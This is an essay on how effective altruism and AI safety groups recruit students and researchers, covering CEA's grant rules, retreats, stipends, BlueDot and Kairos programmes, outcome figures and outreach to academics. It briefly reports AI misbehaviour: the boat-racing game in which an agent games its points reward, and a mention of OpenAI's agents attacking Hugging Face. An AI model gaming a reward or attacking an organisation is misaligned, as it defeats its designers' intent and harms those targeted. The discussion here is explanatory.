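When Dave published his account of Columbia in August 2023, she replied in the comments that the team had been following these problems for some time. She added that perhaps the team's written advice should have included more concrete examples.

Her most important point was that the most common reason, or close to it, for turning a group down was organizers who agreed with EA ideas without understanding them or the main arguments around them. In interviews, the team put several counterarguments to applicants to see how they responded. It told applicants who did poorly to read more and apply again. It admitted some people who misunderstood important arguments, if they knew they misunderstood them, and she conceded that the team sometimes misjudged applicants.

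This screening addresses the right problem. A few counterarguments would probably have shown how little Dave had checked after his first retreat. But an interview tests what an organizer understands that day, and someone who passes can still follow up only with the fellows who agree.

In discussing retreats, she apologized to Dave, who had attended one of CEA's own events, and asked him for suggestions. She said retreats can go very well or very badly, but she rejected his view that they work mainly by lowering people's defences. She argued that they give people time to think and introduce students to others who have acted on EA ideas. She had found her own first retreats intense and had often felt out of place, but she didn't regret going. She strongly favoured people having another community to go home to and a safe way to leave. CEA continued to hold retreats, and that autumn its *Applications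 open* invited organizers to one near Oxford in January, with travel, room and board paid.

CEA had started giving its own stipends only to organizers who asked for them, and it held back part of the payment until the end of the semester to check that they had done the work. She sympathized with Dave's idea of paying according to need but thought need was hard to track, and she said CEA might stop offering stipends altogether. None of this applied to Open Philanthropy's larger scheme, which CEA was not involved in.

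### Whether Columbia's organizers had received the advice

Dave published a year after CEA had told organizers not to evangelize. The advice may never have reached Columbia, because CEA gave it to new groups and Columbia's group was already running when Dave arrived. In 2022, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming*, CEA ended a separate programme for selected universities but continued to support early-stage student groups. The EA Infrastructure Fund stopped funding most university groups at about the same time. *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* referred organizers to Open Philanthropy for pay, and those with early-stage groups to UGAP for guidance. An established group could therefore get money from Open Philanthropy without ever attending the session where CEA gave its advice.

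But the advice was also on a public forum, and Dave had been to a CEA event, so he may well have come across it. If he had, the case suggests that a page of sensible advice has little effect on a new organizer who is excited and has his friends' approval. He may also have followed the part about spending time in proportion to impact and forgotten the rest. Some of what he described may have happened before July 2022. In her reply, the head of the team didn't say whether Columbia's organizers had been through the training.

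The advice is good evidence of what CEA wanted in July 2022, but not of how organizers behaved. In at least one group, Columbia's, organizers behaved differently from what CEA wanted. The advice would have had limited reach even if every trained organizer had followed it. Ninety-seven universities applied for the 2022 round, and CEA didn't yet know how many it could accept. The scheme's successor reported taking 98 organizers from 63 groups in spring 2024 and 97 from 66 groups that autumn.

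### The end of organizer pay

In December 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it would stop paying undergraduates to organize groups of any kind, including AI safety groups. Its survey of the organizers it funded had found that, on average, the money noticeably increased their motivation and hours, and that a few couldn't have organized without it. But organizers also reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning them. Pay that organizers would rather not explain to newcomers comes close to failing the test for pressure tactics. Open Philanthropy called the decision difficult and argued that students who already have unusual ideas to explain shouldn't also have to defend their pay.

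This change is the one most clearly made with outsiders in mind. But Open Philanthropy learned what other students thought by asking the people it paid, and didn't report asking those students directly.

One commenter thought the decision would backfire. Organizers could once defend their pay as cost-effective, and would now have to tell newcomers that it was cost-effective but looked odd, which would be awkward for a club about cost-effectiveness. Another replied that it was not unprincipled to weigh the effect on a group's reputation against the benefits of paying organizers. A third doubted that the stipends had been such good value, since paid organizers may do more work but not enough to justify the expense, and nearly every other student society relies on volunteers.

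The objection about access is harder to answer. When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) explained the change to organizers, one replied that an Open Philanthropy grant had been the most important thing in starting their group, and feared that only well-off students would now organize. One of Open Philanthropy's readers suggested a version of Dave's proposal that would pay stipends only to organizers in financial need, at no more than ordinary campus wages. Neither funder did this. CEA said it currently lacked the capacity to set up part-time pay but would look into it.

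Open Philanthropy handed its funding of EA groups to CEA at the same time, but for a different reason: it wanted to run fewer small-grant programmes. In July 2025 it closed its university programme entirely. *University Group Funding*, from the funder now called Coefficient Giving, directs EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos, which supports them.

### The rules in 2025–26

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) did not bring the stipends back. Under its *Group Support Grants*, groups can't use CEA's money to pay organizers or people who attend their programmes. Large groups normally get $4,500 to $9,000 a year and small ones $400 to $1,500, whereas Open Philanthropy's grants for group expenses had commonly been as high as $40,000. CEA pays up to $5 a person for snacks and, by default, up to $20 a person for one or two meals a semester. In April 2024 these limits were only slightly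 higher, at $6 and $25.

CEA's emphasis can also shift with the purpose of a page. In 2022 McCurdy explained that attendance is a bad measure of success because any group can raise it by offering free food. In August 2025, CEA's *Group Support Grants are back* gave the same effect on attendance as a reason to pay for snacks.

Before a group can receive a grant, one of its organizers has to pass a 20- to 25-minute interview on EA knowledge and on how they would run a group. About three-quarters of active lead organizers have passed. Someone who fails can try again after six months, but another main organizer from the group can apply within two weeks.

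The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) now trains organizers through its Organizer Support Program. CEA's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* recommends the program to people who have spent at least 20 hours engaging seriously with EA ideas, and CEA screens applicants for familiarity with EA and the ability to lead difficult discussions. An introductory fellowship takes two to four hours a week for eight weeks, or 16 to 32 hours in total, so a student could finish one in the spring and lead the next in the autumn, much as critics complained in 2022. CEA's *Apply for OSP Fall '26!* also asks each organizer to record answers to four questions, and CEA sometimes follows up with a call. Successful applicants get at least three hour-long calls with a mentor, who may well notice an organizer like Zack, but only if he describes his own conduct accurately.

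The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) limits retreats mainly through the budget. It funds at most one per group each semester, at up to $150 a person for two nights, and sets a higher bar for retreats because they cost more and are often harder to organize. It doesn't mention pressure as a reason. In its handbook for organizers, CEA (2024) describes retreats as two or more days together, typically outside the city. Its rules of thumb for hosts include to "optimize for coziness", encourage deeper connections and make sure that nobody feels alone. It also advises hosts to explain a venue that looks luxurious. One format it suggests is a workshop to help people who have just finished an introductory fellowship plan their careers, and it recommends ending such workshops with definite next steps.

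A student might enjoy all of this and find it useful, but Dave blamed much the same conditions for his conversion. None of the rules of thumb covers guests who disagree. Organizers could schedule a few hours for reading critics, or ask guests to wait a week before deciding on next steps, and neither would cost any money.

### What CEA advised and what it enforced

The table compares the seven pressure tactics with CEA's advice (the 2022 text, the talk, the reply to Dave and the retreat page) and with the terms of its grants and support programme.

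| Tactic | Advice, 2022–24 | Condition of money or admission, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | Admit ignorance and state your own beliefs | Applicants must show promise at leading hard discussions |
| Hidden tracking | Stop after a few messages; no advice on records | None |
| Social reward | Build close friendships | One or two funded meals a semester by default |
| Isolation at retreats | Have another community to return to | One funded retreat a semester, with a price cap |
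| Guilt | Avoid it | None |
| Urgency | No direct advice | None |
| Money | Explain a venue that looks luxurious | No pay for organizers or participants; spending caps |

CEA enforced its rules mostly where money was involved, which is also where it can check compliance. Groups have to submit a budget and report their spending. They don't report what organizers say to students in private conversations, so CEA could only advise organizers against using guilt and urgency.

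A rule about private records would be easy to write. McCurdy cited Hawking's post criticizing such records, but her advice doesn't mention asking permission to keep them. It even requires some tracking, since she wanted organizers to notice whether women, ethnic minorities or poorer students were dropping out at higher rates. That is a good reason to keep records, and organizers could explain it to students.

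Friendship is the only item on the list that CEA actively encouraged. McCurdy argued that people find it easier to discuss their values and careers with friends, and recommended board games and trips to the beach. She is probably right, but a student whose friends are all in the group has more to lose by disagreeing with it. The only guidance that addresses this risk is McCurdy's advice, in her reply to Dave, to stay involved in other communities.

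The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also kept its focus on highly engaged members. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* set a goal for each pilot group to have at least eight such members graduating every year by 2027. When recruiting organizers, CEA tells them that running a group is among the most impactful things they can do, and that they can multiply their own lifetime impact by steering other students towards high-impact careers. An organizer who believes this will find it hard to accept a promising student leaving, even though CEA says that people should be free to leave.

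Students can also run an EA group without CEA's approval if they don't need its money, and then none of these conditions applies to them.

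## Courses and separate AI safety groups

Most campus AI safety groups now fall outside CEA's rules because a separate organization, Kairos, supports them. Organizers had begun debating the split before Dave published his account of Columbia. In June 2023, CEA's head of university groups wrote notes for organizers deciding whether to run an EA group, an AI safety group or something in between. She found the choice confusing herself. She focused on reasons to be cautious about AI safety groups because Jeyapragasan had already written a more favourable piece about them.

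She pointed out that the success stories came from groups that were about a year old, at top universities, with very talented organizers and a lot of resources. Students with a poor grasp of the subject might annoy professors or speed AI development. She also thought careful reasoning was less "baked into" AI safety groups than EA groups, which at least start from an open question about how to do good. Her rough hope was for well-staffed AI safety groups at the 5 to 15 leading universities for AI, alongside EA groups that would help people compare causes without trying to recruit as many people as possible. But one kind of group can crowd out another, as when EA groups replaced almost all the campus groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can.

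MacAskill argued for separation that August in the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. He had himself felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He could see why local groups might make this worse, since an organizer can count new AI safety researchers far more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Global health and animal welfare had movements independent of EA, while AI safety had mostly developed within it. He feared that AI safety would "end up eating EA" unless it had its own institutions. If it did, he argued, EA could go back to asking how to do the most good and keep several answers open.

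The commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality disagreed. This person had come to AI safety through EA principles and thought it wrong to push such people outside EA, which had taken the problem seriously early and should be proud of that. The commenter had no objection to others building AI safety groups that never mentioned EA, but spending EA's own money and time on them seemed backwards. Another reader expected separate groups to be even more uniform, because people with different priorities would stop meeting. Someone else asked why AI safety had to be a movement at all, when most global health work isn't one.

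Another exchange in the thread helps explain why recruiters kept favouring AI. One commenter argued that money can pay people outside the community to do global poverty work, such as handing out bed nets, but that work on existential risk needs people who care enough to figure out for themselves what to do. Another replied that a community recruiting on this basis would fill up with people focused on existential risk, whether or not they had the right priorities.

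MacAskill was mainly trying to protect EA, but separation also helps newcomers. Students who sign up for an AI safety group know what it is about, whereas Dave's fellows started with charity and reached AI in the sixth week. But students who aren't sure that AI matters most have less reason to come, so the group loses the people most likely to argue.

### How a course works

The model for many of these groups is a course that grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. It was first called AGI Safety Fundamentals and later AI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) In 2022 the team behind it founded BlueDot Impact to focus on courses, hoping to help interested people start a new career.

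In 2024, BlueDot Impact's staff chose applicants mostly by their answers to three open questions and slightly favoured professionals, according to its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Ang (2026) writes in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* that BlueDot now rejects more than half of the applications to its main course. It wants people who are already applying for jobs, building things or writing, and has turned away applicants with impressive CVs who gave three-word answers. Ang suggests that applicants ask themselves, "Will I act on this fully within six months?", and that people who haven't yet thought seriously about the risks take a two-hour introduction first.

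The main course, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, is free and takes 25 hours. Participants complete its five units in five weeks or five days. For each unit, they spend three hours reading and writing, then discuss the material for two hours on Zoom with about eight others and a facilitator. The discussions in BlueDot's 2024 technical course included exercises in which participants taught each other what they had read.

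That course also had a project phase of about 20 hours. Participants got a proposal template, weekly goals and comments from other participants, and paid judges scored the results. BlueDot now runs technical projects as a separate 30-hour course, and *AGI Strategy* ends with each participant choosing a focus and making a plan.

Graduates of BlueDot Impact's course get a certificate and can go on to specialist courses or in-person programmes. BlueDot Impact also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* calls the course the "primary feeder" for its incubator, which helps people start organizations. Staff select the participants with the best written problem statements, interview them and invite some to the incubator.

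### The course and the introductory fellowship

The course is much more open about its aim than the fellowship Dave described. BlueDot promises a "launchpad for your AI safety career" and addresses people who already doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan. Applicants are unlikely to be surprised that the last unit is about careers, whereas Dave's fellows had signed up to discuss doing good.

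Participants don't choose the readings in either programme. The fellowship takes its syllabus from the EA Handbook. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed BlueDot's 2022 curriculum. BlueDot's staff later began writing some of the material because, according to BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024-2026*, nobody had yet presented many of the arguments in an accessible and effective way. Dave didn't think a course solved the problem. He feared that students who became highly engaged would have views "strikingly similar" to those of the people who compiled the handbook and AGI Safety Fundamentals.

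The fellowship devoted one of its eight weeks to participants' own views. The outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* has 25 items. One is "Examining the objections", and the next is for the participant's own assessment. These two items make up a similar share of the course, though other items could also include sceptical readings. The objections come in the unit on strategy, after a unit on how AI could cause harm, so they may address the proposed remedies more than the danger.

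The two differ most in their social ties. A BlueDot participant spends ten hours on Zoom with strangers and can disagree or drop out without having to see them at lunch, whereas a Stanford fellow might have to. But BlueDot also values belonging. Its readings are free online, and the main reason Ang gives for applying anyway is its community of more than 8,000 people.

Both programmes lead to something more intensive. BlueDot offers larger sums, and a grant to leave a job can change someone's life in a way that a free dinner can't. BlueDot advertises these grants openly, but participants who want one still have a reason to avoid sounding too doubtful.

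### What student groups do with the syllabus

Organizers from 13 of the about 70 university AI safety groups at the time compared their experience in meetings and written retrospectives, and around 15 organizers voted on a list of claims at a workshop. Most thought BlueDot's syllabi were a strong base for an introductory programme of around seven weeks. They wanted applications that took at least 15 minutes, and voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half of the applicants.

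They also agreed, by 9 votes to 2, that participants should read during the session. Many students don't read properly at home, and everyone remembers a text better just after reading it, which probably makes the discussion livelier. But reading in the session also means that nobody has time to look up a counterargument before the discussion, which was one of Dave's complaints about retreats.

Organizers agreed almost unanimously that advertising should mention catastrophic or existential risk. But they voted 8 to 3.5 against the claim that they should be as truthful as possible in outreach, even if that meant sounding gloomy. Some may have objected only to the gloom, but a majority still preferred to tell newcomers something milder than what they believed.

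Many of the older social practices remained. All the organizers wanted social events every week or two, and all supported selective membership, with exclusive events and the removal of inactive members. Some groups reserved retreats for members. A student who drifts away from such a group loses friends and invitations, much as she would have at Stanford, even though the group has a public syllabus and an application form.

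The groups had not decided how separate to be from EA. The organizers voted 9 to 3.5 against sharing social events with the campus EA club, but they were unsure whether to actively distance themselves from EA. Some worried that EA's reputation would harm their own, or that students curious about AI safety would stay away because of EA. These worries about outsiders' views were based on the organizers' own impressions.

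Based on its experience in the 2025–26 academic year, when more than 15 of its members found AI safety roles, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative advises other groups to identify promising people during the fellowship, have knowledgeable organizers invest heavily in them, and hold more one-to-one conversations. CEA gave EA organizers similar advice about how to divide their time in 2022. Although the subject is now AI safety, a participant who is quiet and sceptical early in the fellowship is no more likely to get an organizer's attention than under CEA's advice.

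### From CEA to Kairos

In late 2023, CEA planned to split off its support for AI safety groups, which its programme for organizers had mentored for two semesters as a pilot. Covarrubias (2023), in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, set out how CEA would incubate a specialized service for these groups and make it independent within about six months. He argued that the groups needed technical training and a different way of communicating, and that the public identity of CEA's programme was "heavily focused on EA groups". He wanted the service to have its own brand, name and website so that it could reach organizers outside EA's usual networks.

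Covarrubias's reasons were practical and did not include complaints about pressure. The new service was meant to give AI safety groups the level of support EA groups already had. The plan didn't require organizers to treat newcomers differently, although a student who had heard that EA was a cult might find it easier to approach a stall without EA's name on it.

This led to the founding of Kairos in mid-2024. It took over the mentoring programme from CEA, along with SPAR, a part-time research programme that pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers. When Open Philanthropy closed its university programme a year later, Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* announced a single programme combining funding and mentoring for organizers of AI safety groups.

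Kairos has since grown quickly. Kairos (2026) reports that it has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and that its staff has grown from three in January to 12, with 18 planned by the end of the year. Pathfinder has gone from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, about as many as CEA's scheme for EA groups had in 2024.

Kairos has also taken over the Global Challenges Project and its workshops. It expected to run six workshops between June and November 2026, each with about 30 people. Kairos considers short in-person workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already heard of AI safety to work on it full-time. Dave objected to retreats because they work, so he would probably agree that these workshops do too.

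Talent Commons, one of Kairos's new projects, addresses Hawking's complaint about notes taken without asking. It is a shared database of programme participants and job applicants that organizations can search when recruiting. Kairos calls it "consent-first", and the people listed can see everything on their profiles, add to it or leave the database. Kairos was still piloting the database in 2026, and its rules don't apply to student groups that keep their own spreadsheets.

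Kairos also believes that its most promising participants now start useful work within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected. It attributes this mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, and mentions people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. Kairos sees this speed as a reason to invest more in students. A commenter on an early map of AI safety programmes had already met many undergraduates who thought they would very probably have to drop out. The urgency may come from the news, since many applicants mentioned Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, or the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. It may also come from other people in the programme, and Kairos's figures can't separate the two.

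### Applicants, completion and later work

The organizations that run the programmes produced all the figures below. The 2022 figures come from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, and the 2024 figures come from Jones's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024).

| Programme | Figures | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 450 applications and 342 offers; 18 people working on AI safety at the start, 123 by 2024 | BlueDot, from online profiles and a survey |
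| BlueDot alignment course, June 2024 | 67% attended session 8; 50% submitted a project | BlueDot, from its course records |
| BlueDot, all courses, 2026 | More than 10,000 people trained; 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months | BlueDot, with no method given |
| SPAR, 2026 | 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier; well over 500 places expected | Kairos |
| All Kairos programmes to 2026 | About 80 people in full-time AI safety roles | Kairos, by an automated search and a manual check |
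| Georgia Tech group, 2025–26 | More than 15 members placed in AI safety roles | The group's organizers |

Demand has clearly grown, but the completion figures are less impressive and older. A third of the 2024 participants were missing by the eighth session, close to the roughly 30% who dropped out of CEA's virtual programmes in 2021. The two measures differ, but comparing them gives no sign that people stay in a course much longer than in a fellowship. Jones thought an extra week had lowered attendance.

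BlueDot's count for 2022 is the most informative about later work because it used the application forms, which recorded students' plans before the course. Of the 105 additional people working on AI safety by 2024, 85 had already said they wanted to, and BlueDot claims only to have helped them start sooner. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 wouldn't be in the field without the course, although its conclusion counts all of them. At roughly £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20.

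These 20 are also the people a critic would want to interview, because they came with other plans and changed them. Good teaching, pressure, or a job market that was opening up anyway could explain the change. BlueDot surveyed its alumni about what they had done after the course, so their answers can't show how those who decided against the field felt.

The 25% figure is harder to believe as it stands. BlueDot Impact's chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in October 2026 that about two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. If the rate held for all 10,000 people BlueDot has trained, that would be 2,500 people, or about the whole field. But BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, some of the people it trains don't graduate, and "impactful" may cover much more than full-time AI safety work. Any of these would explain the mismatch, but a reader can't tell which one does.

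In an earlier survey of people on the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, the vast majority of the 61 respondents said they would next look for a job, internship or fellowship, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. Many planned more reading or a further degree, and two planned to look for funding. They evidently saw the course as a step towards a career, but most may have seen it that way before they applied, as the 85 did. The survey was also advertised on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, where someone who had lost interest was unlikely to see it.

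### Whether a syllabus can steer

A reading list can pressure participants as much as a facilitator who talks over objections, through what it leaves out and the order of its readings. The facilitator's behavior is easier to complain about, while the list has the same effect in every group that uses it.

BlueDot's records give this objection some support. One of the three objectives of its 2022 course was to motivate participants to work in the field. When Jones reviewed the 2024 course, he wrote that participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood "which parts of AI safety we think people should be motivated to work on". The staff had tried to correct this by shaping participants' projects, but that hadn't been enough, so they revised the second session. Some facilitators had also complained that the course wasn't clear enough about its focus on catastrophe.

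Jones classed this as a problem of motivation, not knowledge, which he thought participants picked up very well. A participant who understood the case for catastrophic risk but was not persuaded would presumably count as a failure of motivation. His concern therefore seems to go beyond that of an epidemiology lecturer who wants students to see why pandemics matter, since those students can grasp the argument and still reject it. Critical thinking was also on his list of skills, but he admitted that the discussions taught it only indirectly.

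Participants can also defer to a syllabus without anyone pressuring them. One person who took the course before knowing much about AI found the arguments confusing and thought many of them didn't make sense, but gave them the benefit of the doubt, assuming their own ignorance was the problem. Only later did they spend a lot of time learning how AI works.

Organizers of a new AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires initially played down catastrophic risk and let the readings introduce it gradually. A physics professor who had come to learn about reducing bias in her research found the subject much bigger than she expected. She kept attending, so she may have been glad. But the organizers had moved her from one topic to another without saying at the start where they were heading, which is what Dave accuses EA of doing in his caricature of the fellowship.

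A public syllabus is easier for outsiders to scrutinise than a persuasive facilitator. Anybody can read it before applying, show it to a sceptical friend or publish a list of what is missing, whereas nobody outside the room hears how a facilitator answers an awkward question. Participants who spend five weeks on the course at home also have plenty of time to check its claims, although those on the five-day version have less.

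Selection may matter more than either. BlueDot picks people with "drive and a bias toward action", which describes Hawking's eager Bob better than sceptical Alice. Rejecting Alice's application is kinder than ignoring her questions for eight weeks, and if she reads Ang's advice first, she may not apply. The people who remain will agree with each other just as much as the group Hawking feared. BlueDot also has a reason to hurry, because the goal in BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* is to grow the AI safety workforce from about 2,000 people to 100,000 by 2030.

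### The missing comparison group

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, Kairos, Pathfinder and SPAR. None had published any comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, criticized BlueDot for giving no definition, denominator or method for its 25% figure. Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, conceded in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so the organizers will never know which later steps the course caused.

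Thomas-Walters proposed a cheap way to test whether a programme makes a difference. Most programmes score their applicants, and those who just miss the cut-off are probably about as able as those who just make it. If many more of those who just made it are working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, the programme probably made the difference. Single cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. BlueDot once did something similar informally, when staff looked up a few rejected applicants and decided they should probably have accepted them. If those applicants had done well in the field, they had done so without taking the course.

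Even a perfect study of this kind would measure careers rather than pressure, and a programme that pressed its participants hard might well score better than one that didn't. To find out whether courses have reduced the pressure, researchers would have to ask people who finished, dropped out or never got in whether they had felt free to disagree and to leave, and ask people from an EA fellowship the same questions. One of Thomas-Walters's readers suggested randomly assigning applicants to different programmes and comparing their progress afterwards. That study could also ask about pressure.

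MATS, a research fellowship that publishes more about its results than most, was reluctant to randomize its admissions. Its representative argued that there may be only a few years left before AGI and that every cohort counts, so accepting slightly weaker fellows for a study might not be worth it. That is a reason not to experiment with admissions, but a programme can still ask people who left why they did.

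## Researchers explaining AI risk to other researchers

Courses only reach people who apply, and busy machine learning researchers have little reason to. Some researchers who worried about AI risk instead made the case to their colleagues in technical terms, at conferences and in their own labs. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) gives the fullest report of how this went. Hobbhahn was a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany, and had no funding for the conversations.

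### The conversations

Hobbhahn counts between 100 and 200 conversations about AI risk over several years, depending on whether short chats are included. Most were with PhD students. He gave an introductory talk in his own lab and another to ELLIS, a European network of ML researchers. He also helped start a local reading group, then closed it because online groups were more efficient. He and a colleague spent about an hour making a poster headed "AI safety introduction—questions welcome" and presented it at two gatherings of roughly 150 and 200 PhD students.

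Most people were more open than he had expected. Many thought AI safety meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. They worried more about people misusing AI, for example to build a surveillance state, than about powerful systems causing unintended harm. After some discussion, though, they usually agreed that the worry about unintended harm was less crazy than it had sounded.

Hobbhahn's conversations went badly when he opened with extinction. Listeners who couldn't picture how AI would kill everyone assumed he wanted attention or didn't do serious research. Some suspected a "Pascal's mugging", in which somebody uses enormous stakes to make a tiny probability seem decisive. Hobbhahn sympathized, because he has the same doubts about people who say overusing fertilizer will end civilization. People were more likely to find the topic interesting when he began with the difficulty of controlling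 AI systems or seeing inside them.

In Hobbhahn's conversations, bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, and postdocs and professors the most dismissive. He offers three explanations: senior people's status depends on their current field, they had much more experience than he did, and they had seen earlier waves of AI hype fade. A reader whose father works close to ML researchers thought the memory of hype explained most of it. The reason matters for recruiting because better models might persuade a professor who is tired of hype but not one who is protecting a career. Hobbhahn had talked to only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued, and he warns against treating his observations as strong evidence.

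Hobbhahn also changed his goal. At first he wanted to convince people, which made most conversations feel like failures, since hardly anyone reorganizes their life after one chat. Dave felt much the same after the retreat he ran. Hobbhahn compares being approached in this older way to meeting Jehovah's Witnesses or someone selling a fake Gucci bag. He also noticed that he was less willing to engage with criticism while he treated his belief as settled. He now tries to explain why some people work on AI safety and lets listeners draw their own conclusions.

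Even people who agreed that the problem was big and knew how they could help rarely changed what they did. In a later review of his post, Hobbhahn put the share who meaningfully changed their actions at "probably still less than 1 in 10". By then he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so his estimate isn't for academics. The nearest figure for researchers comes from Gates's *Interviews*, where 15% of participants later reported doing something new at work.

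### The method, with an example

Hobbhahn advises starting with a technical problem. A speaker can point out that models fail on data unlike their training data, or that nobody can see how they reach their answers, without mentioning consciousness or human-level AI. In 2022 he also suggested a simpler approach, which was to ask people how good GPT-3 already was, what a similar system might do in ten years, and what could go wrong if nobody understood or controlled it.

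He sends papers to people who want to read more, because PhD students and postdocs tend to dismiss blog posts but take preprints seriously, even without peer review. However, his list of three useful texts includes a series of essays from the AI Alignment Forum. He doesn't ask anyone to drop their current work, because academics have to publish to stay in academia and know that many colleagues see AI safety as "not serious". Instead, he looks for ways to get from their research to safety research, offers several options and talks about whichever excites them.

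Suppose a PhD student works on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Hobbhahn would suggest reward design, or inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out the reward from behaviour. A good opening is the boat-racing game that Gates (2022) described to computer scientists at Stanford. The designers wanted the boat to win races but rewarded it for points, and it learned to circle in a corner collecting bonuses.

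With made-up numbers, the student can see why this is hard to fix. Suppose finishing takes 60 seconds, earns 600 points and ends the game, while circling earns 15 points a second. In a 60-second game, circling earns 900 points, so the boat circles. The student adds a 500-point bonus for finishing, which raises the total to 1,100, and the boat finishes the race. Then somebody extends the game to 120 seconds. Circling now earns 1,800 points, so the boat goes back to circling, because the bonus only works in games shorter than about 73 seconds.

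Hobbhahn might then send the student *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a preprint on his list. The student could study how to predict when a reward will fail like this, or try to learn the reward from people who play the game well. Either project could produce an ordinary conference paper and a thesis chapter. If the student asks why it matters outside games, Hobbhahn can talk about more capable systems and, if the student wants to go on, about extinction.

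### Essays and courses that came to catastrophe gradually

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a lab at Berkeley, took a similar approach in writing. His essay series from January 2022 begins with *More Is Different for AI*, which describes two ways of thinking about risk. People who take the "Engineering" view start from problems in existing systems, while those who take the "Philosophy" view reason about very advanced ones, often through thought experiments, and are more confident that such systems could threaten humanity's existence. Steinhardt estimated that the typical ML researcher had about 0% sympathy for Philosophy, and told readers that he had started mostly on the Engineering side.

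He then gave engineers their own reason to care. Models have repeatedly gained new kinds of behaviour as they grew, which *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) calls an example of "More Is Different", after an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. If this continues, future systems may fail in ways that no current system does, and a researcher who studies only current systems will miss those failures. But he also told the philosophers that they undervalued experiments, because results from today's systems can reveal a lot about later ones. A sceptical engineer could accept the argument without feeling that only one side was being asked to change its views.

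Sam Bowman, who studied natural language processing (NLP) at New York University, began with a topic even further from extinction, the credibility of his own field. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) told NLP researchers that they were damaging that credibility by playing down the field's successes. His abstract mentions present-day harms, such as biased systems for screening job applicants, before the "potentially enormous impacts" of later advances. He meant the paper to introduce ordinary NLP researchers to concerns about AI risk, but a reader of the abstract could easily miss that.

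Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spent eight months on a course for people who knew machine learning but might not be open to discussing existential risk. *Introduction to ML Safety* has programming exercises on subjects such as detecting unusual inputs. It covers existential risk most fully in its last part, where an assignment encourages students to evaluate the arguments for themselves. Undergraduates tried the course in 2022 during a paid nine-week summer programme, announced in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*. The Center for AI Safety ran an eight-week version that autumn, and *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* lists another run.

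The Center for AI Safety has since turned towards other fields. Its *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, which ran in 2024, assumes no technical knowledge and lets participants write a critique of AI safety claims as their final project. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson recruited political scientists for a run of the course that ended in February 2026. The Center's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) is for scholars in economics, law, international relations and nearby fields. These programmes may help with a problem noticed by one of Hobbhahn's readers, who mostly talks to behavioural and biological scientists. The brighter ones got excited about AI and human values, then asked whether AI safety insiders would respect their expertise, and the reader had to answer "Probably not".

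### Talks, calls and workshops that named it early

By 2022 Bowman was much more direct. On the NYU page announcing his Alignment Research Group, he called the risk "potentially catastrophic" in the first paragraph. He also asked whether he was really just talking about effective altruism, and answered "a little, but not really". He said he had been in touch with people in the movement since Giving What We Can inspired him to donate, and that some of the group's money came from Open Philanthropy. A suspicious colleague could learn most of what she wanted to know from that page. Bowman led the group until 2024 and now works at Anthropic, on long-term leave from the university.

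Gates's June 2022 Stanford talk had the fairly neutral title "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI", but Gates began by telling the audience that it was really about risks from advanced AI. Within 23 minutes, Gates had moved from recent models and the racing boat to human extinction. Anyone may reuse that part without credit, which makes it a ready-made talk of the kind Hawking's readers discussed, although a computer scientist who borrows it can at least answer technical questions.

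Gates also founded Arkose, which offered one-to-one calls to mid-career ML professionals. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff spoke to 311 of them, for 37 minutes on average and nearly always only once. Arkose's list of what the calls focused on begins with introducing existential and catastrophic risks. Staff then discussed research directions close to the person's own expertise, much as Hobbhahn recommends. More than half of the calls (179) came from e-mails to researchers with papers at three leading ML conferences.

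Of those who gave feedback, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% gave feedback, so only about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to, are known to have said this. Most of the reported effects were small. Arkose's *Operations Lead (Applications Closed)* reports that in an earlier set of 99 answers, 62% of people described an acceleration of up to three months, which could mean a week, and 3% described a significant change of direction. People may also have answered more favorably because Arkose had just given them free advice.

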